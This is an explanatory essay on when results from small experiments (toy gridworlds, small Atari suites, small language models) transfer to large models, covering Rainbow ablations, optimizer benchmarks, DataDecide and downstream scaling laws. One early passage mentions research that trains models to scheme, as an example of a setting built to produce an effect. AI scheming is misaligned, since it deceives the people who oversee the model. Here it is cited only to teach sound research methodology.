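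In 100 such cases, the robots have the fault in 50, and the gridworld shows it in 45 of those. It also shows the fault in 30 of the other 50. So 45 of the 75 positive results are correct, and a positive result raises the probability that the robots have the fault from 50% to only 60%. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 60%, 45 of 50 positive results would be correct, and the probability would rise to 90%.

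| False-alarm rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

A positive result from a second setting with a 60% false-alarm rate raises the probability from 60% to about 69% if its errors are independent of the first setting's. It takes positive results from six such settings to provide stronger evidence than one from a setting with a 10% rate. If the second gridworld shares whatever made cheating easy in the first, it will tend to give the same false alarms, and the probability will stay close to 60%.

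The bottom row resembles a setting that researchers built to produce an effect and adjusted until it appeared, so the effect would have appeared whether or not the target system has it. For example, training a model to scheme shows that a model can scheme, but it is almost no evidence of how often ordinary training produces schemers.

A setting with many false alarms is more informative when the effect fails to appear. In the middle row, a negative result moves the probability by 30 percentage points and a positive one by only 10. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from privacy research of a setting that shows an effect too readily. Researchers want to know whether a language model will reveal private documents from its pretraining data. Pretraining a model again is expensive, so they often fine-tune a finished model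 on the documents several times instead. Models memorize repeated text much better than text that appeared once early in pretraining, so this test overestimates the leakage. Developers who rely on it may give up performance for protection they don't need. But if a model leaked nothing even under this test, that would be fairly reassuring.

### Four checks

Researchers can do several things to find out whether a positive result is a false alarm:

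1. Restore the omitted features one at a time and see when the effect disappears.
2. Repeat the study in settings that other people built independently.
3. Predict a result in the target system before looking.
4. Remove the supposed cause and confirm that the effect goes.

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides software for restoring features. In its toy environments, a researcher can separately turn on and adjust difficulties such as delayed rewards, random noise and irrelevant information. The software can also add some of these difficulties to Atari games and simulated robots. Their effects there were similar but noisier, because complex environments already contain these difficulties to varying degrees.

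Changing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. In a toy task where the agent moves an object to a target, Rajan and colleagues found that the best limit on action strength was inversely proportional to how long each action lasts. A researcher who doubled the duration but kept the same limit might see performance drop and blame the longer duration, even though halving the limit would have fixed the problem.

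The omitted feature is often model size. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small language models that use software tools repeat a call they have just seen fail. In every model family tested, the effect was weaker in larger models. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers declined to estimate the size at which the effect would vanish because it was outside the range they had measured. They suggest testing a model with 8 billion parameters next, which would take only a few hundred passes through the network.

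Independent repetition has been useful in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Several newer optimizers were claimed to train language models much faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and attributes many of the claimed gains to poor tuning. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports that SOAP, one of the newer optimizers, lost its advantage over a properly tuned AdamW in a larger model trained on large batches. The two papers agree less about the other newer optimizers. The first found only modest gains even for the best optimizer, while the second found that AdEMAMix and MARS came out far ahead.

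A failed prediction about the target system can be informative. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses a random-feature model, a simplified network in which training changes only the output weights and leaves the features fixed. If its result carried over directly, the newer optimizers' advantage over AdamW would grow with model size. In language models it shrank, from about 1.4 times AdamW's efficiency at 100 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The researchers suspect that this is partly because language models learn their own features. They could test this by letting the simplified network learn its features too and checking whether the advantage shrinks as the network grows.

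Rajan and colleagues found that DQN did well in one toy environment but Rainbow, which should have been better, did badly. They switched off Rainbow's extra components and traced the problem to a bug in the one that adds noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration. They then saw the same fault in more complex environments.

Removing a cause shows only what matters inside the simplified setting, as with the tests on Schelling's board. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that a result will hold for large ones, and that someone has to test it at the larger scale. For instance, the idea that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent had strong support from small networks and came into doubt only when Shen and colleagues examined a real language model.

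### From small games to Atari

Hessel and colleagues (2018) introduced Rainbow, which combines DQN with six additions, and tested the contribution of each on 57 Atari games. With five runs per game and five days per run, this kind of evidence takes about 34,200 GPU hours, before any tuning. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked whether much smaller experiments would have led to the same conclusions.

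"Revisiting Rainbow" used four simple control tasks, including CartPole and Mountain Car, and five miniature Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. The slowest control task took less than two hours on an ordinary processor. In each environment, the paper tested Rainbow's six components one at a time, both by adding each to DQN and by removing each from Rainbow.

Their general conclusion matched the one from Atari. Each component's value varied between environments, but combining all of them produced the best agent overall. The results differed on distributional learning, in which an agent estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. Hessel and colleagues had found it helpful on Atari, but in the small environments, adding it to DQN sometimes lowered the score and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised it.

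Obando-Ceron and Castro knew the Atari results before they started, and they concede that revisiting a finding is easier than discovering it. Their experiment on loss functions is a better test of transfer, because they found the result in the small environments first. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. Squared error worked much better in every small environment.

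They then tried both losses on 60 Atari games. Squared error with the Adam optimizer clearly beat the original combination of the Huber loss and an older optimizer, RMSProp. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better, which helps explain why DQN's designers chose it. The finding therefore transferred to Atari only for agents trained with Adam. The small experiments could not have revealed this condition because they had all used Adam.

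Small experiments also take little compute to repeat. Obando-Ceron and Castro's first results on the control tasks, from 10 runs each, were too uncertain to support a conclusion. They were able to increase the number of runs to 100, which would be impractical on full Atari games.

Rajan and colleagues found a similar limit to what transfers. In their toy task, performance depended heavily on how long each action lasted, a setting that most researchers leave at its default. When they tuned it for simulated robots, performance doubled in some cases. The insight that duration matters transferred, but they still had to find the best value separately for each robot. They write that their toy environments can provide only "high-level insights that transfer" and cannot determine hyperparameters for complex environments, which need larger networks and larger stores of past experience, for example.

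Researchers can also save computing time by using only some of the Atari games. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Atari-10, ten games chosen so that results on them correlate at over 90% with results on the full collection. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) examines published scores for eight agents and finds that on 15 of the 57 games, their ranking differs substantially from the overall one, so a subset with too many of those games would be misleading. A high correlation for existing algorithms also doesn't guarantee that the ten games will represent the full collection for a new algorithm with different weaknesses.

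Patterson and colleagues reported that shorter training can also change the rankings. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that a major line of research reached incorrect conclusions over five years because researchers assumed that results from long training carry over to short training.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often train small models on several collections of text to decide which one to use for a large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models on 25 collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, the right choice was the one whose largest models did better on average across ten multiple-choice tests.

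Ranking the collections with 150-million-parameter models identified the winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model of that size takes only about 2% of the compute needed for the largest. In terms of the earlier example, the small models detect a real advantage 80% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time, so a win among small models raises the probability of a real advantage from 50% to 80%. These rates come from counting results, unlike the figures in that example, but they apply only to similar collections, tests and sizes.

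Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it to the largest. None led to better decisions for the same amount of compute than ranking the collections at a single size. This is surprising, since a ranking at one size can't show that one collection will overtake another as models grow. The curves they observed often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

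The 80% figure also combines tests with very different results. Small models predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than guessing came from partly trained models of the largest size.

Measuring small models differently improved predictions on some tests. Suppose that better data raises the probability a model gives to the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but a wrong answer still gets 30%. The model has improved, but its accuracy doesn't change because it still ranks the wrong answer higher. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead, their success in predicting the winner on two coding tests rose from about chance to 80%. The change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

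Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise DataDecide for using the same training settings for every collection, although a developer would normally tune the settings to the chosen data. In one of their experiments, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed.

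They explain this by looking at a single training step, which changes the error by approximately

−ηa + η²b/2,

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data point towards lower error on the test text, and b measures how much the curvature of the error works against the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 40, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 10. At a learning rate of 0.001, A reduces the error by 0.00098 and B by only 0.0008. At 0.02, A reduces it by 0.012 and B by 0.014, so the ranking flips.

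If the second term causes the unreliable rankings, a very small learning rate should make the rankings more reliable, because it nearly removes that term. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. With the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and larger models was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. With rates below 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried.

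The single-step formula doesn't fully explain this success. In the example, B reduces the error by 0.032 and A by 0.0125 when each dataset has its own best learning rate, but A reduces it more at a tiny rate. Wang and colleagues prove that tiny rates preserve the correct ranking in sufficiently wide random-feature models, but the same kind of simplification gave the wrong trend for optimizers. Their experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, though their largest models had only about 1 billion parameters.

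### Predicting the scores of larger models

Predicting a large model's score is harder than predicting which of two models will do better. A downstream scaling law predicts a model's score on a task from its error in predicting text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

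The text used to measure prediction error can determine which training data look better. When error was measured on web text, models trained on one collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when error was measured on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' models with those from DataDecide, two independently built settings with ten tasks in common. At least three tasks showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models but rose and fell in the others, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models because they covered too narrow a range of prediction errors. Independent settings can therefore disagree simply because of the range of models trained. Lourie and colleagues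 caution that the two projects may still share biases they missed, and that better methods may eventually make such predictions reliable.

A correlation can change sign as models get larger. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examines whether the models that do best on a test after pretraining still do best after fine-tuning. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the correlation was 0.99 at both 240 million and 1 billion parameters. For WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, it was −0.31 at the smaller size and 0.32 at the larger. A developer who relied on the smaller models' WinoGrande results would have favoured the wrong candidates at the larger size.

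*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that results from small models can transfer to large ones. According to the paper, small models are much more sensitive to hyperparameters, so poor tuning can make regular behaviour seem to appear only at scale. Small models also take little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds of them and check their assumptions statistically. The paper describes such experiments as useful for questions about a model's design but much more limited for questions about training data, where researchers lack a reliable way to predict performance on tasks.

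Research on fine-tuning with DPO suggests that a result may not transfer even between models of similar size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares nine configurations on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The best configuration for one size was tried on another and scored from 0 (still the best) to 1 (now the worst). Moving from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters scored 0. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion, a smaller relative change, scored 0.997, while moving from 0.6 to 8 billion scored only 0.287. On chat benchmarks, the two smallest models ranked the configurations similarly, as did the three largest, but the order reversed between the two groups. A developer who tested only the two smallest models would have had no warning of the reversal.
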